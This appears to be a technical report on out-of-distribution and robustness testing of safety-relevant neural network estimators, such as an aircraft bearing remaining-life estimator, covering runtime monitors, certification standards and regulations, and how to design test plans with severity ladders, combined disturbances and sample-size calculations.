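The two networks agree at every x up to 3, so the same property holds for both, but at x = 4 their estimates differ by 1,000 hours. Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, warn that certified robustness offers no guarantee for OOD data, yet can make a system look ready for safety-critical use.

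Engineers could use the proofs during operation by checking whether each new reading lies within δ of a verified test point. This check would never accept a reading outside the verified regions, but it would reject many ordinary readings if those regions are sparse.

### Monitors and fallbacks

A runtime monitor checks a system while it is in use. For each monitor, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying the assumption it checks, the signal and how often it updates, the alarm threshold, the response and its deadline, and who is responsible for resolving the event. For the bearing, the assumption could be that the readings resemble the training data, and the signal could be a Mahalanobis distance computed after every flight. If the distance exceeds the threshold, a maintenance engineer would disregard the estimate and inspect the bearing before the next departure.

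A monitor can also check the output. In a collision-avoidance demonstration that Cofer describes, a neural network and a conventional backup planner each proposed a route, and separate software predicted where both routes would lead and chose between them. The engineers tested the setup with an intentionally defective network. Such a check can catch a bad output even when the input is familiar. It is harder to build for estimates of a bearing's remaining life, because nobody can quickly compute the right answer. A partial check is to look for sudden rises in the estimate, since remaining life should fall by about an hour for each hour of use.

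*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes monitoring the network's internal features as well. The monitor would discard an estimate if the features that normally support it were missing, even if the image looked valid and the output seemed confident.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that engineers have to judge a monitor by how many wrong estimates still get through, and warns that very good OOD detection results can give a false impression of safety. In the runway study, for example, Dario and colleagues combined their OOD monitor with one for the ODD and one for the network's internal features. On the uncorrupted test images, the three together caught 48% of the errors but rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 41%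 of the errors. The error rate was 20.2% across all the images and still 17.7% among those the monitors accepted.

If the fallback for a bearing is servicing at fixed intervals, each false alarm costs the airline some of the savings that justified the estimator. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more wrong estimates through.

The fallback also has to work when the estimator fails. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics and similar systems, warns that a shared sensor, model or timing failure can disable several safeguards at once. Suppose a vibration sensor comes loose and reads slightly low, but still within its normal range. The estimator then predicts too long a life, the input monitor detects nothing unusual, and a backup rule based on high vibration doesn't trigger. An inspection on a fixed date doesn't depend on that sensor.

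## What do regulators and standards require beyond the admissible bounds?

As of December 2026, none of the main published rules and standards for aircraft, road vehicles or the EU market sets a number for how far past the admissible bound a developer must test. Most call for some testing with abnormal inputs, but the developer chooses the magnitudes and pass marks and must justify both.

### Abnormal inputs in conventional aircraft software

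Testing with abnormal inputs is older than machine learning. DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), the standard for conventional airborne software, sorts software into levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Levels A to D require two kinds of test case. Normal-range cases use valid inputs, including the values at the ends of each range. Robustness cases use invalid inputs, such as out-of-range values or corrupted data, to check that the software still responds as it should.

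Suppose a conventional program reads a bearing's temperature and is required to raise a fault flag outside −40 to 120 °C. Testers might enter −40, 20 and 120 as normal cases, and −41, 121 and a missing reading as robustness cases. They don't have to try every temperature above 120 because the same branch of the code handles them all. These temperatures form an equivalence class, which a few values can represent, so how far past the limit the testers go hardly matters. The main exception is a value too large for its allotted memory, which they check separately.

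A neural network usually has no such branch. Its estimate may be sensible at 121 °C and absurd at 150 °C, so a test at one distance past the limit reveals little about another. With conventional software, testers also measure how much of the code their tests have run, since code that never ran may point to a missing test. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that this measure is useless for a neural network, because a single test case can reach 100% coverage.

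Engineers can recover part of the old method by putting a conventional range check in front of the network. Every reading above 120 °C then gets the same response, and a few tests are enough to confirm this. But the check won't catch an unfamiliar combination of readings if each one is within range.

### EASA's concept paper

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, adapts these ideas to machine learning. It is guidance rather than law, but Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA can apply the paper's objectives to an individual project through special conditions. Issue 03 was still a proposal in September 2026.

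Three of the objectives in Issue 02 concern disturbances:

- Objective LM-11 asks for an analysis of the learning algorithm's stability when the training data or the random initial weights change. Training the same network from ten seeds, as Le and Cao did, would provide this kind of evidence.
- Objective LM-12 asks the applicant, the company seeking approval, to verify the trained model's stability under expected disturbances such as sensor noise. The checks must cover the whole ODD, including edge cases (rare in one parameter) and corner cases (rare in several).
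- Objective LM-13 asks the applicant to verify the model's robustness in adverse conditions, such as snow or fog for a camera.

Under another objective, LM-02, EASA requires applicants to set their own stability and robustness metrics, with acceptable levels for each, when they plan the training. Its only guidance on magnitude is that the perturbation in a stability check should represent the ODD. EASA doesn't set a minimum share of test points that must be verified.

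Even a small δ can extend past the ODD. If a temperature sensor may be off by 2 °C, a stability check at 119 °C covers readings up to 121 °C, one degree above the limit in the earlier example. The applicant has to decide whether the estimate must stay within tolerance above the limit or a range check should reject those readings. A range check would also reject some readings from bearings whose true temperature is within the ODD.

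EASA gives even less detail for inputs clearly outside the ODD. It prefers test data from real operation but accepts synthetic data where appropriate, such as for conditions at or beyond the limits of the flight envelope (the range of speeds, altitudes and loads in which an aircraft can safely fly). It doesn't specify how far beyond those limits the data should go.

An approval also doesn't automatically apply to new conditions. If a manufacturer wants to use an approved model in a new installation, EASA expects the manufacturer to verify stability and robustness again, even if the model hasn't changed. A bearing estimator approved for one aircraft type would probably need new tests before use on another with a hotter gearbox.

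According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially accept machine learning only in components below levels A and B, and only if the model learns offline from labelled examples. These restrictions limit the damage that a badly chosen test could do.

### Advice from the MLEAP project

EASA commissioned a research project called MLEAP to find practical ways of meeting its objectives. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out and published their results in May 2024. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, in *MLEAP Final Report*, compare three approaches to robustness:

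| Approach | Examples | Best use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Error measured on disturbed test data | Stability of both the training process and the trained model | Can't sample every input |
| Formal | Solvers and bound propagation | Stability of the trained model | Mostly local proofs |
| Empirical | Field trials and expert review | Less critical applications | Lower confidence in the results |

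They recommend combining the approaches to cover as much of the input space as practical. For a bearing estimator, engineers could prove stability around recorded readings, then use random sensor faults to test larger disturbances, where proofs tend to fail. The recommendation doesn't specify how much of each is enough, and it doesn't bind EASA.

The comparison also shows that the available tools fall short of EASA's objectives. LM-12 requires stability across the whole ODD, but Galibert and colleagues write that current methods can mostly verify only local properties, except for models with few enough inputs. They still consider the objectives workable, based on tests in aviation, space, healthcare and the car industry. An applicant would have to sample the inputs that local proofs don't cover, and sampling can miss a narrow region where the estimate jumps.

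### The rules and standards still to come

EASA has begun to turn its guidance into regulation. On 10 November 2025 it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, with general requirements for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale that the proposal addresses how a system behaves on data from outside its intended operational domain (*Navigating the Runway*). Ryan (2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*) reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation.

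In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants whether their evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. It also explains that an AI tool used by an approved organisation, such as a maintenance company, needs formal qualification in proportion to the risk if staff rely on its output for safety-related work, but may not need any if they fully and independently verify that output. The requirements for a bearing estimator could therefore differ greatly depending on whether it only suggests which bearings to inspect first or allows an airline to skip inspections.

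The detailed technical standard isn't ready either. EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, is developing it as ED-324 with the American standards body SAE International, which calls it ARP6983. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation from that month, gives June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, still lists the standard as a draft and now gives a publication target of 31 December 2026. A companion document on use cases is due in mid-2027.

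The first edition will cover only levels C and D. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, report that the working group hasn't agreed on guidance for levels A and B. They also describe a disagreement about emphasis, with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) concerned that the draft concentrates on the development process instead of on evaluating the finished model.

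The FAA wants applicants to write requirements for measurable characteristics of the model, such as its sensitivity to perturbations and its behaviour, including its output on inputs outside the ODD. Applicants must then show that the deployed system meets these requirements. Collins Aerospace has agreed with the FAA on a means of compliance for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. The network performs a level D function, and the pilot can ignore its recommendations.

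### The ISO/IEC robustness standards

The ISO/IEC 24029 series applies to neural networks in any industry. Part 2, published in 2023, covers formal methods and describes the stability properties that the bearing work uses throughout. Part 3 covers statistical methods, and a draft of it dated 8 December 2025 went out for comment.

In the draft of Part 3, ISO (2025) separates in-domain robustness, which covers rare conditions within the intended domain of use, from OOD robustness. Its example is a speech recogniser for the German spoken in Germany. Testing it with background noise measures in-domain robustness, while testing it on Austrian German measures OOD robustness. Users can learn from the second test what to expect if they use the recogniser in Austria, but the test doesn't imply that it has to work there.

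An organisation must document which kind of robustness it is assessing. For out-of-distribution robustness, it must also name the other domains it is considering or define what counts as unusual. The draft does not prescribe a list of domains, and it lists random noise of increasing magnitude as one possible stability test.

The draft is stricter about the order of work. The organisation has to set and justify a threshold before the assessment, and it must test disturbances in meaningful combinations as well as one at a time. The threshold can take several forms, including:

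- the largest acceptable drop in performance
- the largest acceptable share of failed tests
- the largest acceptable probability that a disturbance breaks the property.

An estimator can pass or fail depending on whether the threshold limits the rise in error or the error itself. In the earlier example of two bearing estimators, noise that moved the estimates by 10 hours raised A's error from 10 to 14.1 hours and B's from 2 to 10.2. If the error may rise by at most 5 hours, A passes and B fails, although B is still more accurate. A 12-hour limit on the error itself would instead fail A and pass B.

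A probability threshold determines how many tests the organisation needs. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one disturbance in 1,000 breaks the property, it would need 2,995 independent random tests with no violations. The result holds only for disturbances like those in the tests, so if the engineers tested noise of up to 5%, the result doesn't cover noise of 10%.

If an organisation hasn't set a threshold at the start of a project, ISO lets it set one during development, taking the model's baseline performance into account. This timing is also a loophole, because an engineer could measure the network's performance and then set the threshold just below it, and the main safeguard against that is the written justification.

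### Road vehicles

Car makers distinguish between a system that breaks and one that works as designed but isn't good enough. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a short circuit. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", including hazards from a function's limits. For example, a camera may fail to detect a pedestrian in fog without having any fault. A bearing estimator that gives a poor estimate for an unfamiliar but correct reading would be the same kind of problem.

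ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers test the known hazardous scenarios and improve the system or restrict its use. They also have to look for unknown hazardous scenarios, for example through long road trials or random simulations, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. This requires more than testing at a larger δ, because making a known disturbance stronger won't reveal a kind that nobody has thought of.

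The developer sets the validation target, which can be hard to meet. To show with 95% confidence that a hazardous event happens less than once per million kilometres, a car maker would have to drive about 3 million kilometres without one. If it then changed the model, it would have to justify using those kilometres as evidence for the new version.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI to these two standards. According to the engineering software company Ansys, the older standards don't adequately cover the kinds of error AI models make or when a model's performance is sufficient. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers derive safety requirements for the AI system and support them with evidence. It doesn't set a single perturbation magnitude or pass mark for all vehicles, whose sensors and functions vary widely.

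### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, which may involve backup or fail-safe plans. They must also be protected against deliberate attacks, including adversarial inputs. The article doesn't specify perturbation sizes or pass marks, but it requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. A separate article on risk management requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds they defined beforehand.

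The European Commission planned to apply most of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, has since postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as machinery.

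For aviation, Article 108 of the Act instead requires EU lawmakers to take the high-risk requirements into account when they write the sector's rules, and EASA drafted NPA 2025-07 in response. A manufacturer of bearing estimators therefore has to track EASA's timetable as well as the dates in the Act.

### Who decides how far to test?

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Who sets the magnitude and pass mark | Main constraint on that choice |
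|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | In use since 2011 | Developer, through the software requirements | Tests must include invalid inputs |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance | Applicant | Perturbations must represent the ODD |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Unpublished draft | Not final | Not final |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Draft of December 2025 | Organisation doing the assessment | Threshold set and justified before the test |
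| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Published | Developer | Remaining risk must be acceptable |
| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk duties postponed | Provider | Level must be "appropriate" |

In aviation, the authority can reject a weak justification, but it has no reference value to compare with the applicant's choice. The applicant also knows far more about the sensors and the model than the authority does.

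There are good reasons to leave the choice to applicants. The MLEAP project studied a system that transcribes air traffic control speech, one that finds damage in photographs of aircraft and one that keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft. A 10% disturbance doesn't mean the same thing for all three, and a French or Chinese accent can't be expressed as a percentage. A fixed test could also reward the wrong answer, for instance if passing it required a bearing estimate to hold steady when the change in vibration is large enough to indicate a crack. And once the tests are public, developers can train their models to pass them without making the models more robust to anything else.

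One argument for fixed minimum tests is that applicants can otherwise make a test easier to pass by choosing a small perturbation magnitude. Setting the threshold in advance doesn't prevent this if the engineers already know roughly how the model will perform. Applicants may also overlook a fault that a standard list would include, such as a sensor stuck at one value. Without common tests, a regulator can't easily compare an estimator tested with perturbations up to 5% with another tested up to 40%.

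Aviation already uses fixed tests for hardware. EUROCAE (2026) describes ED-14, which RTCA publishes in the United States as DO-160, as a cornerstone standard for environmental conditions and test procedures. It groups test levels for conditions such as temperature and vibration into categories, and the right category depends largely on where in the aircraft the equipment will be installed. The manufacturer has some choice, but can't substitute an easier vibration test of its own. Similarly, the wind changes that Goupil used for the air-data tests came from certification guidance.

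A similar scheme could work for sensor faults. A standard could require tests with offsets of one, two, five and ten times the sensor's rated error. For a sensor accurate to 2%, that means offsets of 2%, 4%, 10% and 20%. These offsets would have a physical basis and would make results for different estimators easier to compare. At the largest offsets, an estimator could pass by raising an alarm instead of giving an accurate estimate, since handing control to an operator is an acceptable way to achieve robustness under ISO's draft. Applicants would still have to add disturbances specific to their system, and the standard's writers would need records of real sensor failures to know whether ten times the rated error is large enough.

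## How are out-of-distribution tests chosen for a safety-relevant model?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses inputs that exceed the admissible bound or are unlike the training data. Engineers who have to choose their own tests can start from the harm they want to prevent and work back to the inputs that could cause it. For the bearing estimator, the dangerous error is overestimating remaining life. The engineers then decide which disturbances to simulate, how large to make them, how many tests to run and what counts as a pass.

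### From hazards to disturbances

Some events that could mislead the bearing estimator are:

| Event | Effect on the readings | Test input |
|---|---|---|
| The vibration sensor's mounting works loose | Vibration reads too low | Recorded signal with reduced amplitude |
| A technician fits a badly calibrated temperature sensor | Every temperature is wrong by the same amount | Recorded temperatures with an offset |
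| The temperature sensor ages | The error grows over time | Recorded temperatures with a drift |
| A cable breaks | The readings fall to zero | Recorded signal replaced by zeros |
| The airline starts flying from a hotter airport | The readings and the rate of wear both change | Records from bearings that ran in hot conditions |

The first four are sensor faults. They don't change the bearing's true remaining life, so engineers can add them to existing records and still know the right answer. A hotter climate may wear the bearing out faster, so testing it requires new records.

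One fault often changes several inputs by different amounts, as in the earlier example of a vibration sensor that reads 2% too high. Engineers therefore need to alter the raw signal and recompute the condition indicators. Altering the indicators one by one would mostly test combinations that a loose mounting never produces. Engineers would also have many inputs to alter, since Ladner and colleagues list between 400 and 800 for the competition's bearing networks.

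The NADIR project on air-data probes also starts from physical causes, such as contamination of the probes or damage during maintenance. Goupil specifies two cases for the tests with a falsified spoiler position. In one, a single spoiler appears fully deflected, and the other represents a hydraulic failure. These tests use long stretches of flight in which altitude and attitude change as little as possible, so that any reaction is likely to come from the false reading.

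Engineers can also look for gaps in a test plan by considering disturbances at different scales. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of the MLEAP project, distinguishes changes to images at the level of pixels, domains, objects, scenes and whole scenarios. For a bearing, the levels might be a single wrong reading, a faulty sensor, an unusual flight and an unusual service history. A plan that tested only sensor noise would miss the last two.

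### Increasing the magnitude until the estimator fails

A severity ladder is a series of tests that applies one disturbance at increasing magnitudes. It starts at or below the admissible bound and continues until the estimator fails its pass criterion. The result gives a safety margin:

margin = magnitude at failure ÷ admissible bound

Suppose the temperature sensor is accurate to 2 °C, and the engineers use that as the bound. They test offsets of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 °C, and the estimate stays within tolerance up to 8 °C but not at 16 °C. The margin is then between 4 and 8 times the bound. If the estimator also passes at 10 °C and fails at 12 °C, the margin is between 5 and 6 times the bound. Doubling the offset takes five tests to reach 32 °C, while steps of 2 °C would take 16.

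Engineers need to run the ladder in both directions, because a sensor that reads too low may do more harm than one that reads too high. They should also continue for a few steps after the first failure, because an estimator can fail at one offset and pass at a larger one, as in the earlier examples of spikes and periodic functions. They should base the margin on the smallest magnitude at which the estimator fails.

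Recordings of the same bearing type will have different margins. If the typical recording fails at 12 °C but the weakest 5% fail at 3 °C, the typical margin is 6 and the margin for the weakest recordings is 1.5. The lower margin is more useful for safety.

The margin is the failure magnitude divided by the admissible bound, so a manufacturer can double it without improving the network by lowering the bound from 4 °C to 2 °C. A report therefore has to give the failure magnitude as well as the margin.

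Some disturbances need more than one series of increasingly severe tests. Goupil's vertical gust builds up to 10 knots over two seconds and lasts for ten. Testers could make it stronger, more sudden or longer, and each change might produce a different margin. Goupil instead fixes all three values, which makes results easy to compare between detectors but doesn't show how close a detector that raises no false alarm is to its limit.

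### Several disturbances at once

Real faults can coincide, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Three disturbances at six severity levels each, including zero, give 6³ = 216 combinations. One has no disturbance, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have all three.

*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) runs 91 tests and uses the results to predict the other 125, each of which combines three disturbances. The simplest prediction assumes that the disturbances act independently. If a classifier gets 90% of images right under blur, 80% under a contrast change and 70% under rescaling, it should get 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% right under all three. The tests with two disturbances check this assumption. It often fails, so the method trains a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the 91 results to predict the other 125.

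Arif and colleagues tried this on four image tasks and one language task. More than 90% of the predictions were within 10 percentage points of the measured accuracy, although this count includes the combinations used for training. They reported an overall error below 7%. The training results included no combinations with all three disturbances at level 3 or above, and for those combinations the error in average accuracy reached 10.9 points on the worst task. Predictions were therefore least reliable for the most severe combinations, which are important in a safety test. Arif and colleagues suggest adding a few tests with three disturbances at once when engineers suspect that the three interact.

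Their experiments cover only tasks where an answer is right or wrong. With an estimator, pass/fail results can also hide errors that add up. Suppose three faults each raise the estimate by 4 hours and the tolerance is 10 hours. Each fault alone passes, and so does every pair, at 8 hours, but all three together raise the estimate by 12 hours and fail. A model trained only on pass/fail results from the single faults and pairs would predict that all three together pass. If the engineers record the deviations in hours instead, the model can extrapolate from 4 and 8 to 12.

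Another approach is to select combinations so that every pair of levels from two different disturbances appears at least once. For three disturbances at six levels, 36 tests are enough. If the levels are numbered from 0 to 5, the tests can cover every combination of the first two disturbances, with the third set to the remainder when their sum is divided by 6. This method assumes that most failures require only one or two particular levels, which isn't true in the 4-hour example. However, it tests many triple combinations directly instead of predicting their results.

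Some combinations of disturbances make no physical sense. For example, a loose mounting can't affect a vibration sensor's signal if the sensor's cable is broken. Total severity is a poor guide to which combinations to exclude. In one of the driving tests by Arif and colleagues, two distorted images had the same total severity, but only one looked like a plausible photograph. Arif and colleagues leave the choice of disturbances and levels to experts on the application.

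### Holding out a whole operating condition

Some operating conditions change how bearings wear, and adding faults to old records can't reproduce them. To test such a condition, engineers remove all its records from the training data, train a network on the rest and measure its error on the removed records. If the bearings ran at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 revolutions per minute, engineers can remove the records at the highest speed to test extrapolation to higher speeds, or those at the middle speed to test whether the network can interpolate between the other two.

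All the data from a given bearing has to go in either the training set or the test set. If time windows from the same bearing are in both, the network can recognise the individual bearing and appear to handle the new condition. The NASA memorandum *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) likewise requires test data to be independent of the training data.

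Engineers can't predict how a model will do on an out-of-distribution test. The airflow-prediction networks described earlier did well on notchback cars, which were absent from their training data, but a turbofan estimator did much worse on a type of fault it hadn't been trained on.

Run-to-failure records are expensive, so a manufacturer will want to train the final network on all of them, including those held out for the test. The network that goes into service is then different from the one that passed the test. The test is evidence that the training method can work when a condition is missing from the training data, but the final network still needs its own tests. The manufacturer could instead keep one condition out of training permanently, which gives direct evidence about the final network but may make it less accurate in that condition.

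### Searching for the worst case

Severity ladders test only the patterns engineers chose, so a worst-case search may find a more harmful pattern at a smaller magnitude. Engineers can exclude patterns that no sensor could produce by letting the search vary only physical quantities, such as the temperature offset, the rate of drift and the loss of vibration amplitude. This also makes the search far easier, because it covers three quantities instead of several hundred inputs.

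Suppose the model passes every ladder up to an offset of 8 °C or an amplitude loss of 8%, but a search finds that it fails when a 3 °C offset and a 3% amplitude loss occur together. The engineers would lower the margin to match and check whether one event, such as damage during maintenance, could cause both.

A search for failures gives weaker evidence when it finds none. Mu and Lim warn that rankings of models based on attacks may be wrong, especially if a model was trained with the same kind of attack. A test team should therefore use a different search from the one the developers used in training.

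### The smallest harmful shift in the data

The tests so far change one recording at a time, but a network's average error can also rise because difficult conditions become more common, even if every input is familiar. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) measures stability by the smallest change to the whole data set that raises the average loss to a chosen level, r. The loss can be any measure of error, such as the absolute error in hours.

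The change can alter each recorded input x to a new value x′, and can give the record a new weight w, where w = 2 makes it count twice. For a finite set of records, the stability is the minimum of

average of [θ₁ · w · ‖x′ − x‖² + θ₂ · (w ln w − w + 1)]

subject to two conditions:

- the average of w · loss(x′, y) is at least r
- the average of w is 1.

The first term penalizes corrupting inputs, and the second penalizes changing how common they are. The true value y stays fixed. The numbers θ₁ and θ₂ set the strength of the first and second penalty, respectively, and setting either to infinity rules out that kind of change.

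As an example with new weights only, suppose 90% of readings come from warm bearings and 10% from cold starts. Two estimators have these errors:

| | Error when warm | Error at cold start | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator A | 5 hours | 25 hours | 7 hours |
| Estimator B | 6 hours | 16 hours | 7 hours |

The engineers set r at 15 hours. A's average error reaches 15 hours when cold starts make up 50% of readings, and B's only when they make up 90%. With θ₂ = 1, the formula gives a stability of 0.51 for A and 1.76 for B. A and B have the same average error on the original data, but B can withstand a much larger shift.

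With corruption only, the calculation concerns how far the readings have to move. If A's error grows by 4 hours for every unit that a reading moves, the readings must move by 2 units on average to raise the average error from 7 to 15 hours. The penalty is smallest when every reading moves equally, and with θ₁ = 1 it is 2² = 4. That 4 isn't directly comparable with the 0.51, because their relative size depends entirely on θ₁ and θ₂.

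Blanchet and colleagues used the measure to compare three ways of training a small network to predict whether a Californian earns more than $50,000. Ordinary training gave the least stable network. Adversarial training worked best when the shift was mainly corrupted inputs, while a method that puts more weight on difficult examples worked better when the shift was mainly new proportions. Choosing between these two methods therefore requires some idea of which kind of shift is likely.

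The measure can also be computed for one input feature at a time. On the same task, the network was unusually sensitive to a feature that recorded whether a person was American Indian. Closer analysis showed that its accuracy was 82% overall but 72% for the racial group with the lowest accuracy. For a bearing, the same method could show which sensor most needs a backup.

The measure has limits as a safety test. Reweighting the records can't add a missing condition, such as cold bearings when all the records come from warm ones. For neural networks, the calculation also relies on a gradient search for harmful inputs, and if the search misses the worst ones, the network looks more stable than it is. The result has no physical unit, so it is more useful for comparing estimators than as a pass mark.

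### What counts as a pass?

A single tolerance for every magnitude would be either too loose for ordinary noise or impossible to meet with a broken sensor. Engineers can instead divide the magnitudes into zones. The limits below are invented, for a temperature sensor with a bound of 2 °C:

| Zone | Temperature error | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the bound | Up to 2 °C | The estimate moves by at most 10 hours |
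| Just past it | Above 2 °C, up to 8 °C | The estimate is at most 20 hours too high, or the system raises an alarm |
| Far outside | Above 8 °C | The system raises an alarm, and staff inspect the bearing before the next flight |

In the first zone, if the undisturbed estimate is at most 10 hours too high, a further shift of 10 hours makes it at most 20 hours too high. The same 20-hour limit applies just past the bound, in the second zone, but there the system may also respond with an alarm.

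In the middle zone, either a correct estimate or an alarm has to count as a pass, because detectors often miss moderate shifts. In the far zone, a correct estimate without an alarm counts as a failure, because an estimate based on a badly wrong temperature is probably right only by luck.

Agogino and colleagues define a robust response to an input outside the ODD as one that doesn't violate the requirement on the model's intended behaviour, so an alarm passes only if the requirement allows one. In the NADIR wind tests, an alarm counts as a failure. The MLEAP project holds its system for transcribing air traffic control speech to the same maximum word error rate of 10% regardless of noise, accent or speaking speed.

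An estimator could pass both outer zones by raising an alarm for every input, so the plan also needs a limit on false alarms. Suppose an airline checks each of 100 bearings on four flights a day. A false-alarm rate of 1% would cause four unnecessary inspections a day. If the airline would tolerate only one a week, the rate would have to be about 0.04%.

Testers have to check the fallback as well as the alarm, because a correct alarm is useless if it reaches the maintenance team after the aircraft has left or if nobody has the parts to inspect the bearing.

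### How many tests?

If an estimator fails a share p of all possible tests, the chance that it passes n independent random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 0.1%, this chance must be at most 5% when p is 0.1%:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 = 2,994.2

This gives the earlier figure of 2,995 tests without a failure. Other limits need these numbers:

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed without a failure |
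|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A plan that allows one failure needs about 4,740 tests for the 0.1% limit. The engineers have to choose between the two plans before testing, because switching plans whenever a failure appeared would lower their confidence below 95%. If they retrain the network to correct the failure, they have to restart the count.

The tests also need to be independent. If an engineer adds random noise 2,995 times to recordings from 30 bearings, the results can support a claim about noise on those recordings, but the sample still contains only 30 bearings. If failures depend mainly on the individual bearing, passing on all 30 rules out only failure rates above about 9.5%.

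The largest limitation, noted earlier, is that the result covers only conditions like those sampled. Suppose an estimator fails 5% of the time at cold starts and never otherwise. If cold starts make up 1% of the tests, the overall failure rate is 0.05%, and the estimator has a 22% chance of passing all 2,995 tests. On a winter route where 40% of starts are cold, the failure rate is 2%, or 40 times as high, so a test result that was correct for the original mix of conditions would be badly misleading there.

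There is no statistical way to choose OOD tests, because engineers can count how often ordinary conditions occur but have no reliable frequency for conditions missing from the records. They have to invent a distribution of faults, and their 95% confidence holds only for that distribution. Running more tests makes the estimate more precise but doesn't make the distribution more realistic.

The staged sampling of Webb and colleagues has the same problem, because it also needs an assumed input distribution. It does produce examples of failures, which engineers can study. When it finds none, it stops once its estimate falls below a preset threshold and reports a probability of zero, but this doesn't prove that failures are impossible.

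No general rule sets the number of tests by how serious a failure would be. Agogino and colleagues list the kinds of evidence a certification process could require, but do not say how much is enough for a given level of risk.

### A worked test plan

The following plan is an illustration with invented numbers. It assumes the bearing estimator uses one vibration sensor and one temperature sensor. The engineers have 60 run-to-failure bearings that they didn't use for training, ten from each of six operating conditions. They take five time windows from each bearing at different stages of wear, 300 in total. "Zones" refers to the three pass criteria above, and the far zone starts above four times the bound.

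| Disturbance | Bound | Magnitudes | Number of tests | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vibration noise | 2% | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32% | 2,995 at each magnitude | Zones |
| Temperature offset | 2 °C | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 °C, up and down | 3,000 | Zones |
| Temperature drift over the window | 2 °C | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 °C, up and down | 3,000 | Zones |
| Loss of vibration amplitude | 2% | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32% | 1,500 | Zones |
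| Dead sensor | None allowed | Each sensor at zero | 600 | Alarm and inspection |
| Noise, offset and amplitude loss together | As above | 36 combinations of six levels, including zero | 10,800 | Zone of the most severe disturbance |
| Worst-case search over offset, drift and amplitude loss | As above | Up to the bound, then up to four times the bound | 600 searches | Zones |
| Held-out operating condition | Not applicable | Each of six conditions in turn | 300, on six retrained networks | At most 20 hours too high, or an alarm |
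| Steady rise in the wear indicators | Not applicable | 5, 10, 20% | 900 | The estimate falls |

The last row uses the range of steady shifts from the verification competition and follows Kirov and Rollini's monotonicity requirement. It is meant to detect an estimator that passes the stability tests by hardly responding to anything. The engineers would also run the undisturbed recordings to measure the false-alarm rate.

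Apart from the searches, the plan contains 35,075 tests, which need about 35 seconds of computing if the network takes a millisecond to produce an estimate. Bearings are scarcer than computing time, because each of the 60 had to be run until it failed. Even if every test passes, 60 bearings can only rule out a failure rate above about 4.9% between bearings. Passing under all six operating conditions rules out only a failure rate above 39% for new conditions, and that assumes the six were picked at random.

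The test for loss of vibration amplitude is likely to be the hardest to pass. The plan requires an alarm at a 16% loss, but a worn bearing whose sensor reads 16% low may look exactly like a healthier bearing with a good sensor, and no monitor could tell them apart from that signal alone. The engineers would have to add a second vibration sensor or schedule regular checks of the mounting, because relaxing the criterion would hide the problem without fixing it.

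### Conditions that nobody thought of

Any such plan is limited to disturbances that somebody foresaw. A new type of grease or an unusual repair might change the readings in a way that isn't listed in the table.

Hazard analysis answers part of this objection, because engineers can start from an effect without knowing every cause. If they ask what happens when the vibration reads too low, they will cover a loose mounting, a damaged sensor and perhaps a fault that nobody has seen before. This works only if the new cause has a familiar effect, so it fails if the new grease changes the relationship between vibration and wear while each reading still looks normal.

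Manufacturers can also restrict the ODD. If they tested only one type of grease, they can approve the estimator only for bearings that use it. Maintenance staff can follow that rule, so the manufacturer doesn't need to know how the estimator performs with other greases. This is probably the strongest response to an untested condition when somebody controls or records that condition, but it can't exclude a condition that nobody notices. Agogino and colleagues point out that redefining the operating environment can affect the requirements, safety assessment and design of the whole system, so a late restriction may be expensive.

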